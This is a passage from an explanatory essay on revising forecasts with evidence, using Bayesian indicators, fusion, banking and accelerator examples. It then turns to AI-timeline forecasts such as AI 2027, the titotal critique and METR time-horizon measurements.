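An investor deciding whether to back a fusion company has to choose before the first commercial station opens, but she can change her mind as earlier evidence comes in, such as how well the prototypes work.

### Indicators

An indicator is an observable event that is more likely if a scenario is on course than if it isn't. Suppose the investor gives a 20% chance to a scenario in which the first commercial fusion station opens by 2040. If the scenario is on course, she thinks there is an 80% chance that a prototype will produce more electricity than it uses by 2032. If it isn't, she puts the chance at 40%. Statisticians call these two figures likelihoods. For a scenario $S$ and an indicator $E$, Bayes' rule is

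$$P(S \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(E \mid S)\,P(S) + P(E \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)}$$

If the prototype succeeds, the probability of the scenario rises to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8} \approx 0.33$$

If 2032 ends without a success, it falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.8} \approx 0.08$$

Other indicators are much less useful. She might put the chance that some experiment breaks a fusion record by 2032 at 90% if the scenario is on course and 80% if it isn't. A new record would make the news, but it would only raise her probability for the scenario to 22%, because a record is likely either way.

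An indicator can also be too rare to be worth much. If a government ordered ten fusion stations by 2032, the investor would become very confident, but she thinks this has only a 2% chance if the scenario is on course and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, note that measures based only on the ratio of the likelihoods ignore how likely the event is to happen at all. They use the value of information instead, which is the amount of uncertainty that the answer would remove on average:

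$$\text{VOI} = H(p) - q\,H(p_1) - (1-q)\,H(p_0)$$

Here $p$ is the scenario's current probability, $q$ is the probability that the indicator occurs, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the scenario's probabilities if the indicator does or does not occur, respectively. The function $H(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$ measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certainty to 1 for a fair coin.

| Indicator by 2032 | Scenario's probability if it happens | If it doesn't | Value of information (bits) |
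|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype produces net electricity | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.078 |
| Experiment breaks a record | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.009 |
| Government orders ten stations | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.006 |

The prototype is about twelve times as informative as the government order, but the order better fits one common definition of an indicator. Pherson Associates' *IALEIA Webinar Indicators Presentation* (2012), a training presentation for intelligence analysts, defines an indicator as a set of conditions that would be very unlikely to occur together without the event. An analyst who followed this definition strictly would watch for dramatic signs that probably won't appear even if the event occurs.

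### Where the likelihoods come from

Nobody has seen a commercial fusion station open, so the investor can't look up how often a successful prototype came first. She could look at other technologies, such as ordinary nuclear power or jet engines, and count how often a working prototype led to a commercial product within eight years. She could also run a model of the industry many times and compare the runs in which a station opens by 2040 with the rest. But then the likelihoods would include the model's mistakes, so she couldn't use them as an independent check on the model.

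The investor often has to rely on expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. When people can't avoid a choice, they have to use expert judgements that are imprecise and disputed. The investor can at least check how much the imprecision matters. If her 40% estimate could be anything from 20% to 70%, a successful prototype would raise the scenario's probability to between 22% and 50%.

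People may find it easier to say how an event would change their minds than to give likelihoods. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and forecasters about events that would change their estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated the chance of each event, and the risk of extinction if the event happened and if it didn't.

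Such answers have to fit together, and anyone can check whether they do. The present probability must equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

$$p = q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_0$$

The investor's figures pass the check, because she gives the prototype a 48% chance of working and $0.48 \times 0.33 + 0.52 \times 0.08$ is 0.2, which matches her current estimate. If she had said that a failure would lower her estimate only to 15%, the average would have been about 24%, and she would have had to change one of her figures. The check doesn't identify which figure to change, and figures that pass it can still be wrong.

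McCaslin and colleagues found that their questions due to be answered by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. But informativeness here means how much eight forecasters expected the answers to change their minds, and they made some of their forecasts in a minute or less. Once the answers are known, researchers can check whether the forecasters change their estimates as they expected.

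Dai and colleagues used prices on a prediction market, where traders bet on future events, instead of asking people. They had eight language models suggest indicators for 293 market questions, then measured how far the price moved when each indicator was settled. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline with random timing, so good indicators seem hard to find even for questions that people bet on every day.

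### Writing indicators down in advance

An analyst who looks for signs only after the event will nearly always find some. Suppose ten things could be taken as signs of the fusion scenario, and each has a 30% chance of happening even if the scenario isn't on course. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens anyway is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

If the investor reads about the one that happened and forgets the nine that didn't, she will become more confident for no good reason. A list written beforehand would include all ten.

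The wording has to be specific enough that people can't argue later about whether the event occurred. Dai and colleagues compare several questions that might help someone forecast an American recession. "Will investment in AI data centers plateau or contract in the next six months?" has a fairly clear answer, but people could argue about whether the economy is showing signs of weakness, since some part of a large economy is weak in almost any year. The wording also needs a deadline, because without one the investor could wait for the prototype forever and never count its absence as evidence.

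Planners with several scenarios can write a group of questions for each. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal of this kind by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, who want the answers to give early signs of which future is emerging. A good question for this purpose asks about an event that is more likely in some scenarios than in others, so a question about a new fusion record should be left out if the record is equally likely in all of them.

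Writing down an indicator commits the analyst to changing her probability, but it needn't commit anyone to a policy. Sarma and colleagues advise against using indicators of AI progress as trip wires for automatic responses. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people disagree about what it means when a system crosses it. For instance, AI systems have passed professional examinations, but no single milestone of this kind led to a dramatic change in policy.

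### What to update

New evidence can change one number in a model, the way the model works, or how much people trust it. Suppose customers withdraw 20% of a medium-sized bank's deposits in a day during a scare, when the central bank's staff had assumed 5%. The simplest response is to change the parameter to 20% and run the model again.

But suppose customers also withdrew money from a second bank, which had lost nothing, because it used the same banking app. In the staff's model, depositors leave only banks that look weak, so no value of the parameter can produce these withdrawals. The staff have to change the model's structure by adding a link between banks that share an app.

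Changing the parameter anyway may hide the problem. A high enough value might match the total withdrawn nationwide in the last scare, but the model would then predict too many withdrawals at weak banks and none at the healthy bank, making it a poor guide to the next scare.

The staff may also find that the model has done badly in three scares, each time in a different way. In that case they won't know what to change, but they should have less confidence in all its results, including those that no scare has tested.

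People who disagree about a scenario can use the same distinction to find out why. The forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests putting one's own probabilities into the structure of someone else's model. If the investor does this with an engineer's model and gets the engineer's answer, they disagreed about structure, but if she gets her own earlier answer, they disagreed about the probabilities.

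Modellers need a record of their assumptions to know when any of this is necessary. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted a system that lists each assumption in an AI risk model with the evidence for it and the modellers' confidence in it. They generally agreed that modellers should update a model when important new evidence appears, not only on a schedule. The staff's record would include the claim that depositors leave only weak banks, and somebody would recheck that claim after the scare at the second bank.

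### Which assumption failed?

When a prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions behind it must be wrong, but the failure alone doesn't show which one. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this argument about experiments in 1906. People usually blame the assumption they trusted least.

Suppose the staff predict a calm week from two independent assumptions: that the banks' accounts are accurate, and that depositors believe the government's guarantee of their savings. The prediction is certain to succeed if both are true and to fail otherwise. One member of staff gives the accounts a 90% chance of being accurate and the guarantee a 60% chance of being believed. Before the week begins, she thinks the prediction has a $1 - 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.46$ chance of failing. After it fails, her probabilities that each assumption was false are

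$$\text{accounts: } \frac{0.1}{0.46} \approx 0.22 \qquad\qquad \text{guarantee: } \frac{0.4}{0.46} \approx 0.87$$

The probabilities add up to more than 1 because both may be false. A colleague who started with the opposite figures would blame the accounts with the same confidence. Both people reasoned correctly from the same failure, and they need other evidence, such as an audit or a survey of depositors, to settle their disagreement.

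Astronomers faced the same choice in the 1840s, when Uranus wasn't following the path they had calculated from Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. He calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Mercury also strayed slightly from its calculated path, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, later named Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades without success. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit by replacing Newton's theory of gravity.

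The two repairs looked equally reasonable when Le Verrier made them, and both gave astronomers a place to look. A repair is ad hoc if it protects the model from a failed prediction without adding anything new to check. Claiming that Vulcan was invisible after the searches failed would have saved Newton's laws again, but nobody could have tested the claim.

The fusion company might make a repair of this sort if 2032 passes without a working prototype. It could tell the investor that the scenario is still on course and the prototype is merely late. This may be true, but she has already allowed for it. Her 20% for the scenario included a 16% chance that the prototype would work by 2032 and a 4% chance that it would come later and a station would still open by 2040. The failure rules out the first version. Comparing the remaining 4% with the 48% she gave to a late prototype and no station by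 2040, she gets

$$\frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.48} \approx 0.08$$

This is the same answer as before. She can accept the company's explanation, but she can't accept it and keep her 20%.

Changing a date isn't always an ad hoc repair. Sarma and colleagues see AI forecasters' revised dates as healthy updating on evidence. The fusion company would have a better case if it attributed the delay to a cracked magnet, gave a new deadline, and let the investor inspect the replacement.

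### When the argument may be flawed

A loss of confidence in the whole model matters most when the model gives a very low probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the chance that the reader wants is

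$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose the argument looks solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

The answer is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. It would hardly change if the report's figure were one in a trillion.

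One in a thousand is a low estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Serious errors are probably more common than that, because many flawed papers never get retracted.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old from how fast it loses heat, but nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. The designers of the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, so they expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

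If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, allowing for a possible flaw in the report raises the estimate, because the true risk could be lower but almost any other figure is higher. The same reasoning lowers a model's estimate of 99.9999%, while a small chance of error barely changes a moderate estimate such as 10%.

The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is the hardest part to estimate. It can't be whatever number a worried critic suggests, because a critic could suggest that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody has a plausible mechanism for this, and that not dropping the pencil seems equally likely to destroy the world. Critics of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, did propose mechanisms, including small black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist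 Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance of disaster below $10^{-40}$. If the safety argument had a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, that bound could hold only if the chance of disaster after a flaw were below about $10^{-36}$, and nobody could justify such confidence about what happens when the best available argument is wrong.

A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and either one, if sound, limits the risk to one in a billion. Both are flawed only once in a million cases, so the total risk falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. Mangano and Steven Giddings used this approach in a 2008 safety analysis, where they made three arguments. First, small black holes would evaporate. Second, any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped the ones that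 cosmic rays make, and if those were dangerous, they would already have destroyed it. Third, even if black holes neither evaporated nor kept a charge, any kind that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The third argument draws on observations of stars, so it doesn't depend entirely on the theory behind the first two.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

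Unlike a prediction of Neptune's position, a forecast about people can change what they do. Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a computer chip kept doubling became a target for the industry. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore as calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with the doubling. The researchers think forecasts of advanced AI can work similarly, since optimistic ones attract money and talent.

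A public forecast can make some indicators less informative by influencing them. Suppose an investor gives her scenario for a fusion power station a 20% probability. She thinks fusion companies have a 60% chance of raising another $10 billion by 2032 if the scenario is on course and a 30% chance if it isn't, so seeing them raise the money would increase her probability to 33%. Then a famous forecaster predicts a station by 2040, and investors rush in. The chances of the companies raising the money are now 90% and 85%, so seeing it happen would increase her probability only to 21%. The money may still help engineers build the station, which would be a reason to increase her estimate, but she should count it as a cause of success, not as evidence that other investors have learned something about the technology.

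A warning can also prevent the event it describes. Suppose the bank staff's model gives a 20% chance per decade of a week with ten failures, or 5% if the central bank limits loans between banks. A rival model gives 2% in both cases. The two models start with equal weight, and a decade passes without such a week. If the central bank did nothing, the weight of the staff's model falls to 45%. If it limited the loans, the weight falls only to 49%, because the two models gave similar chances of a quiet decade, 95% and 98%. The staff should therefore publish both the 20% and the 5%. If they publish only the 20%, critics will say that the model failed and the staff will say that its warning prevented the failures, without much evidence for either claim.

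### When nothing happens

Even without anyone's intervention, a quiet period may be weak evidence. Suppose an analyst gives a 20% chance that a country's early-warning system is dangerous, meaning that it has a 1% chance each year of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Otherwise she considers it practically safe. After 20 years without a war, the probability that it is dangerous is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.99^{20}}{0.2 \times 0.99^{20} + 0.8} \approx 0.17$$

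If a dangerous system had a 10% chance of starting a war each year, the same 20 years without a war would reduce the probability that the system is dangerous to 3%. Quiet years are strong evidence against a disaster that should have happened by now, but not against a rare one. They are no evidence against a danger that begins later. If the analyst is worried about a computer that will take over from human officers in 2040, both the safe and the dangerous versions predict peace until then.

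The analyst can learn more from smaller events that should happen more often. Ord and colleagues suggest checking a risk estimate against minor disasters if the model also predicts how common those are. A dangerous warning system should produce serious false alarms more often than a safe one, and the analyst can count them before any of them starts a war. Incidents involving AI systems, such as those of 2026, could be used to check models of AI catastrophe in the same way.

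Another problem arises if the disaster would leave nobody to observe it. Physicists had argued that particle accelerators were safe because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions, many at much higher energies, throughout the Earth's history without destroying it. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that everyone who considers this evidence must live on a planet that survived. Even if such collisions destroyed most planets, all the remaining observers would see a long record of safety. We therefore can't tell from the Earth's survival whether the universe is safe or whether it is dangerous and we were lucky.

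Earth's survival doesn't show whether particle collisions often destroy planets, because observers would find themselves on a surviving planet either way. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the time at which Earth formed. If collisions often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, before many disasters had occurred, but Earth formed rather late. From this and earlier work on accelerators, they estimated that the risk from accelerators was less than one in a trillion per year. By then, an accelerator on Long Island had been running for five years, based on a safety report that overlooked the problem with using Earth's survival as evidence.

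The bank's staff don't need this correction. If ten banks failed in a week, plenty of people would still be around to notice.

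## Checking forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

Forecasters of advanced AI get new evidence more often than fusion investors do, because researchers test the latest AI systems every few months. The tests can't show when AI will do all of a company's programming, since that hasn't happened yet, but forecasters can extend the trend in the results. Their conclusions then depend partly on the tests and partly on untested assumptions.

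### AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a story about the near future. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that take over its programming in 2027 and soon make its research many times faster. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, so OpenBrain is under pressure to keep using a system it isn't sure it can trust.

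In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explain the calculations behind the date. They estimated when a company would first have a system they call a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 copies of the system for each of its human research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two models starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Lifland and Jurkovic started with a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, which METR had measured for the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then estimated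 how fast horizons would grow and how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | METR's measurement |
| Time for the first doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | METR's trends, weighed by judgement |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% | Recent data and general arguments |
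| Horizon of a superhuman coder | 10 years | 1.5 months | Judgement |

The two forecasters gave most of the remaining probability to a constant doubling time. They also allowed for the work of making the system cheap and fast, and for AI speeding up AI research. Then they ran the model many times, drawing most inputs at random from a range. Both got a median of 2027, and Lifland's 80% range ran from 2025 to 2039.

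Neither Lifland nor Jurkovic thought that a superhuman coder would probably arrive by 2027. After considering factors outside the models, such as geopolitics, Lifland gave a median of 2030 and Jurkovic gave 2028. Three professional forecasters had a combined median of 2033. In the models, 2027 was one of the most likely single years, which is a weaker claim than readers might infer from the title *AI 2027*.

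Their second model starts from the point when AI systems roughly match the best people on a set of AI research tasks. It then adds months for what those tasks leave out, such as working in a huge codebase or without automatic feedback. Lifland added 5.5 months for difficulties nobody had thought of, and the professional forecasters added 14.7. Rasmussen's reactor team could use physics to limit what they might have missed, but nobody has a comparable argument about what AI systems still need to learn.

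### How much the growth curve matters

This example is not a forecast, but it shows how strongly the result depends on the third row of the table. Suppose the best AI system has a horizon of 16 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours, or about a working year, takes seven doublings, because $16 \times 2^7 = 2{,}048$. That takes 28 months at four months per doubling, about 20 months at 89 days, and about 45 months at 196 days. The 89-day and 196-day doubling times are both realistic, since the METR report that Lifland and Jurkovic used found a doubling time of about 3.5 months from 2024 onward and 7 months from 2019 to 2025.

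Now suppose that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. If $t$ is the time for the first doubling and $d$ is 0.9, the time for $n$ doublings is

$$t + td + td^2 + \dots + td^{\,n-1} = t\,\frac{1-d^n}{1-d}$$

As $n$ grows, $d^n$ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds $4/0.1 = 40$ months.

| Doublings | Horizon reached | Four months each | Each 10% shorter |
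|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 working year | 28 months | 21 months |
| 14 | 130 working years | 56 months | 31 months |
| 28 | 2 million working years | 112 months | 38 months |
| Unlimited | Infinite | Never | 40 months |

The choice of curve changes the forecast date for the first working year by only seven months, but the curves diverge widely after that. The 10% reduction matters too. If each doubling took only 5% less time than the last, the working year would arrive after 24 months, but the limit would come at 80 months instead of 40.

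The accelerating curve also makes a large disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic matter less to the forecast date. If a working year has 2,000 hours, Lifland's ten-year threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. Suppose the time horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, and leave out the model's other adjustments. With a constant doubling time, it reaches Jurkovic's threshold after 45 months and Lifland's after 73. On the accelerating curve, it reaches them after 29 and 37 months. A forecaster who is confident about the curve hardly needs to know what a superhuman coder requires, so she should have very good evidence for the curve.

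### The critique by titotal

In June 2025 a pseudonymous writer called titotal published a long critique of the model. Lifland and his colleagues replied in December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. One of titotal's objections was that the accelerating curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the horizon is today. With the figures from *AI 2027*, it would take 45 months to get there even if today's AI systems could only do tasks that take people 15 nanoseconds.

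Lifland and his colleagues replied that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. They think doublings get easier as AI systems become more capable, so a much weaker system would also have a much longer doubling time. For example, suppose that doubling a 15-minute horizon takes five months. One millisecond is about 20 doublings below 15 minutes, so on the same curve the first of those doublings takes

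$$\frac{5}{0.9^{20}} \approx 41 \text{ months}$$

and all 20 together take about 30 years. This removes the absurd result. It also means that the curve is only as good as the claim that doublings get easier, and the reply gives two arguments for that.

The first argument starts from an AI system that is better than people at tasks of every length. METR measures a task's length by how long people need for it, so this system would probably have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such a system ever exists, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential. That acceleration could still begin late, for example after ten years of steady doubling. Lifland and his colleagues also accept that the horizon might become extremely long rather than infinite, which would weaken the argument.

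Their second argument is that long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, whereas short ones depend more on specialised knowledge. An improvement in planning should therefore help with many long tasks at once. This is plausible, but Lifland's experience as a programmer suggested to him that the effect becomes substantial only for tasks that take weeks or months. When he estimated the difficulty of various doublings without looking at what his answers implied, he found that the model's curve was too aggressive at short horizons. He kept the curve because he couldn't find a better one that was equally simple.

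Another of titotal's checks was to run the model backwards and compare it with the past. The model includes a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research, which starts at about 1.1 and reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Run backwards, the multiplier soon fell below 1, as if earlier AI systems had made researchers slower than having no AI at all. The cause was a mistake in the code. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1, so that halfway to the superhuman coder it would be

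$$1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} \approx 1.87$$

but the program interpolated the whole multiplier:

$$\sqrt{1.1 \times 8.5} \approx 3.06$$

This was a failure of verification, and nobody needed to see a superhuman coder to find it.

Correcting the mistake delayed the median by nine months. With all the corrections that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, suggested, plus a few from the forecasters themselves, Lifland's median in the simpler model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The corrected accelerating curve fits past horizons much better, but Lifland and his colleagues call this lucky because they hadn't tested the fit before they published the model.

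*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a model should match past data, and finds titotal too strict in several places. A close match would be reassuring, but it couldn't show whether the model's forecast is right. titotal drew several curves that fit the past about equally well but then diverge, and Lifland and his colleagues agreed that anyone can do this. The past data are few and noisy, and the curves differ most at horizons that no system had reached.

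They disagreed more about what the model is for. titotal objected to people basing life decisions on it. Lifland answered that people can't avoid relying on some estimate. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school is relying on a guess about how soon AI will do legal work, even if she never thinks about it. He is right that she needs an estimate, but that doesn't show that the model improves on her intuition. Showing that would require comparing models and intuitions on questions with known answers.

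### Why the forecasts moved

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has three stages. AI first takes over coding, then acquires research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), and finally improves itself without human researchers. With Lifland's median inputs, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old one predicted January 2027 if growth accelerated and September 2028 if it didn't.

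The group breaks the five years between January 2027 and December 2031 into four parts:

- About two years come from a smaller speed-up of research by AI before the superhuman coder arrives. Part of this was the coding mistake.
- About one year comes from new estimates of inputs, mainly the ones that control how horizons grow.
- About one year comes from slower projected growth in computing power and staff.
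- About one year comes from including the computing power that experiments need, which the old model had left out.

Only about 0.6 of the five years came from comparing the old model with later measurements, which showed 80% horizons growing more slowly than Lifland's median inputs had implied. (Measurements at a 50% success rate might have matched the model better, because Claude Opus 4.5 did well on those.) Most of the change came from people rethinking how AI research works. They may well have improved the model, but a forecast that can move by more than four years without much new evidence is at least that uncertain. Lifland's original 80% range, from 2025 to 2039, allowed for a change this large, though the median of 2027 alone would not have suggested it.

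Since then the forecast dates have moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports forecasts for a slightly different milestone, the automated coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The first reason given is a switch to a new version of METR's measurements. In August 2026 the project reported that its dates had moved slightly earlier again, and that better models and evidence had made it somewhat more confident in them.

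Lifland has always adjusted his models' results using his own judgement. In 2025 his more complicated model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he chose 2030 because he suspected the model had faults he didn't know about. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to right, which seems to favour his judgement over the old model. However, he is comparing both dates with a newer forecast, and no superhuman coder exists yet.

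The same problem affects some older forecasts that the AI Futures Project credits with a surprisingly good record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the human brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010, but in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning around 2000 and chose dates in the late 2020s. Moravec's first date has already proved wrong. The others look good mainly because many forecasters now give similar dates.

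A second model can also seem to confirm the first when both depend on the same assumption. The AI Futures Project notes that leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and that this was growing 4.1-fold a year. If it continued, they would earn $100 trillion a year, which is most of the world economy, in about

$$\frac{\ln 5000}{\ln 4.1} \approx 6 \text{ years}$$

Extrapolating from revenue gives the end of 2031, close to the date from time horizons. Revenue and test results are different kinds of data, so the agreement gives the date some support. But both calculations assume that a steep curve won't flatten, and the project points out that every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually leveled off.

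### Scenarios without a forecast

Other groups avoid these difficulties by not claiming to know what is likely. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), sets out five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether AI research automates itself and speeds up or plateaus, and in whether one developer or many control the most advanced systems. CFG calls the scenarios plausible and wants policymakers to test their plans against all of them.

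CFG's researchers started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. Of the $2^9 = 512$ possible combinations of answers, they discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into about ten types.

One of CFG's judgements removed a quarter of the combinations, or 128 of the 512. CFG rejected every future in which the United States and China race to build AI but nobody has automated AI research, because it thought governments wouldn't treat AI as an urgent security matter until someone had. But those futures seem possible, whether or not they are likely, since two governments could each spend $10 billion on a race because they expected automated research that never came.

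CFG discarded some scenarios because they were less useful. For example, it left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, but said this was not because they were unlikely. A reader therefore can't assume that a missing future is improbable, or estimate the chance of misuse by counting the scenarios that include it.

Its consistency rules also need checking. One rule excludes scenarios with both a clear front-runner (at least a year ahead of every competitor) and a narrow American lead over China, unless an international agreement exists. CFG's list of questions defines a narrow lead as less than a year, which conflicts with an American front-runner. But its explanation of the rule defines the lead as at least a year, which an American front-runner would satisfy. A close reading of the method is enough to find this sort of mistake.

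A claim that something is possible is also harder to refute. In the scenario where AI plateaus, money for large data centres becomes harder to find in late 2025, and progress has slowed by late 2026. If investors kept spending, this story would be wrong, but AI could still plateau in 2030 for another reason. A forecaster who gives probabilities for dates takes a greater risk of being wrong, and people can learn more from her mistakes.

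A scenario can be useful without any probability if its purpose is to find faults in a plan. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how the group found such a fault in its own proposals. While writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder, its members realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They then added an urgent programme to develop it.

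Finding this fault required only that the pause could fail in the way they described. The group also warns that writing one future in detail can make it seem more likely to the writer and make her more confident about the parts she skipped. It recommends writing several scenarios with different starting conditions, but this helps only if the scenarios don't all share an unexamined assumption.

### When the tasks get too long

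Measurements should eventually show whether the growth of time horizons is accelerating, but horizons may become too long to measure before then. The two curves that start at 16 hours with a first doubling of four months are still close after one year, at 128 hours for the steady curve and 167 for the accelerating one, and that difference would be hard to detect even with good data. After two years they are at about 1,000 and 6,600 hours, and the difference would be obvious if anyone could measure horizons that long.

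METR has to time people on every task. If it wanted 30 timings of 16-hour tasks, it would need 480 hours of skilled work, which is 12 weeks for one person. For 2,000-hour tasks, 30 timings would take one person 30 working years. AI systems would have advanced by the time people finished the longer tasks.

If a system can do nearly all the tasks in the set, its horizon lies beyond the longest of them, and METR has to extend a fitted curve to estimate it. Small differences in success rates can then change the estimate greatly. Suppose a system succeeds at 90% of eight-hour tasks and 85% of 16-hour tasks. If the logarithm of its odds of success falls by the same amount with every doubling in task length, its success rate would reach 50% at about 215 hours. If it had instead succeeded at 88% of the 16-hour tasks, a difference of less than one task in a set of 20, the estimate would be more than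 13,000 hours, or nearly seven working years.

Kokotajlo has pointed out further oddities in the measurements. The people timed on longer tasks tended to be more skilled, so long and short tasks aren't measured on quite the same scale. An AI system can also get better at some tasks but end up with a shorter measured horizon, because one smooth curve is fitted to tasks of every length. More success on short tasks can make the curve steeper, so that it falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

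He thought in December 2025 that these problems probably made little practical difference. He was more worried about the cost of long tasks. He feared that METR would have more or less stopped measuring horizons by 2027, and that people might then be unable to tell whether horizons were still doubling at a steady rate or growing faster than that. The measurements may therefore stop just as the two curves start to predict clearly different results.

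### The missing validators

In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues describe the same weakness across the field. They observe that the best AI systems often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release, after which it can no longer show progress. Developers may also train their systems on a benchmark's questions, on purpose or by accident, and then a high score is weaker evidence of ability than it seems. The researchers recommend tests that add new questions every month and secret question sets that developers can't train on.

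They also found that nobody independently validates the models that influence policy and investment. They would like critics to challenge the models' main assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses, and compare predictions with outcomes as they occur. These critics should not work for the organisations whose futures the models predict. The case of *AI 2027* shows that this can work. Two outsiders found errors that changed the results, and the AI Futures Project paid each of them $500. But this depended on two people choosing to spend time on one model.

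Anyone comparing forecasts also has to check that they are about the same event. In one large survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The second event also requires companies to adopt the machines, which may explain some of the 69-year gap. But asking about the same event in a different way can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, so many respondents probably had no settled opinion.

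Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates for advanced AI, and they think this agreement strengthens the evidence for an earlier arrival. But the methods may rely on some of the same evidence, since one striking new AI system could lead survey respondents, traders and modellers to change their minds in the same month.

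The report recommends that policymakers plan for several possible futures and decide beforehand what would make them reconsider. Its two examples are an AI system that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own and the automation of more than half of AI research. Either should lead people to revise plans that assume advanced AI is decades away.

The first trigger could be met soon if horizons keep growing. A three-week project takes about 120 hours, which is about three doublings above 16 hours, or a year of growth if horizons double every four months. But a system with that horizon at a 50% success rate would still fail half the time on such projects, so planners need to decide how reliable it must be before the trigger counts as met. The second trigger is harder to observe. AI companies know best how much of their research AI does, and Sarma and colleagues expect some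 to be reluctant to publish this. Outsiders would have to guess from indirect signs, which would be much less reliable.

### Claims that rest on observed trends

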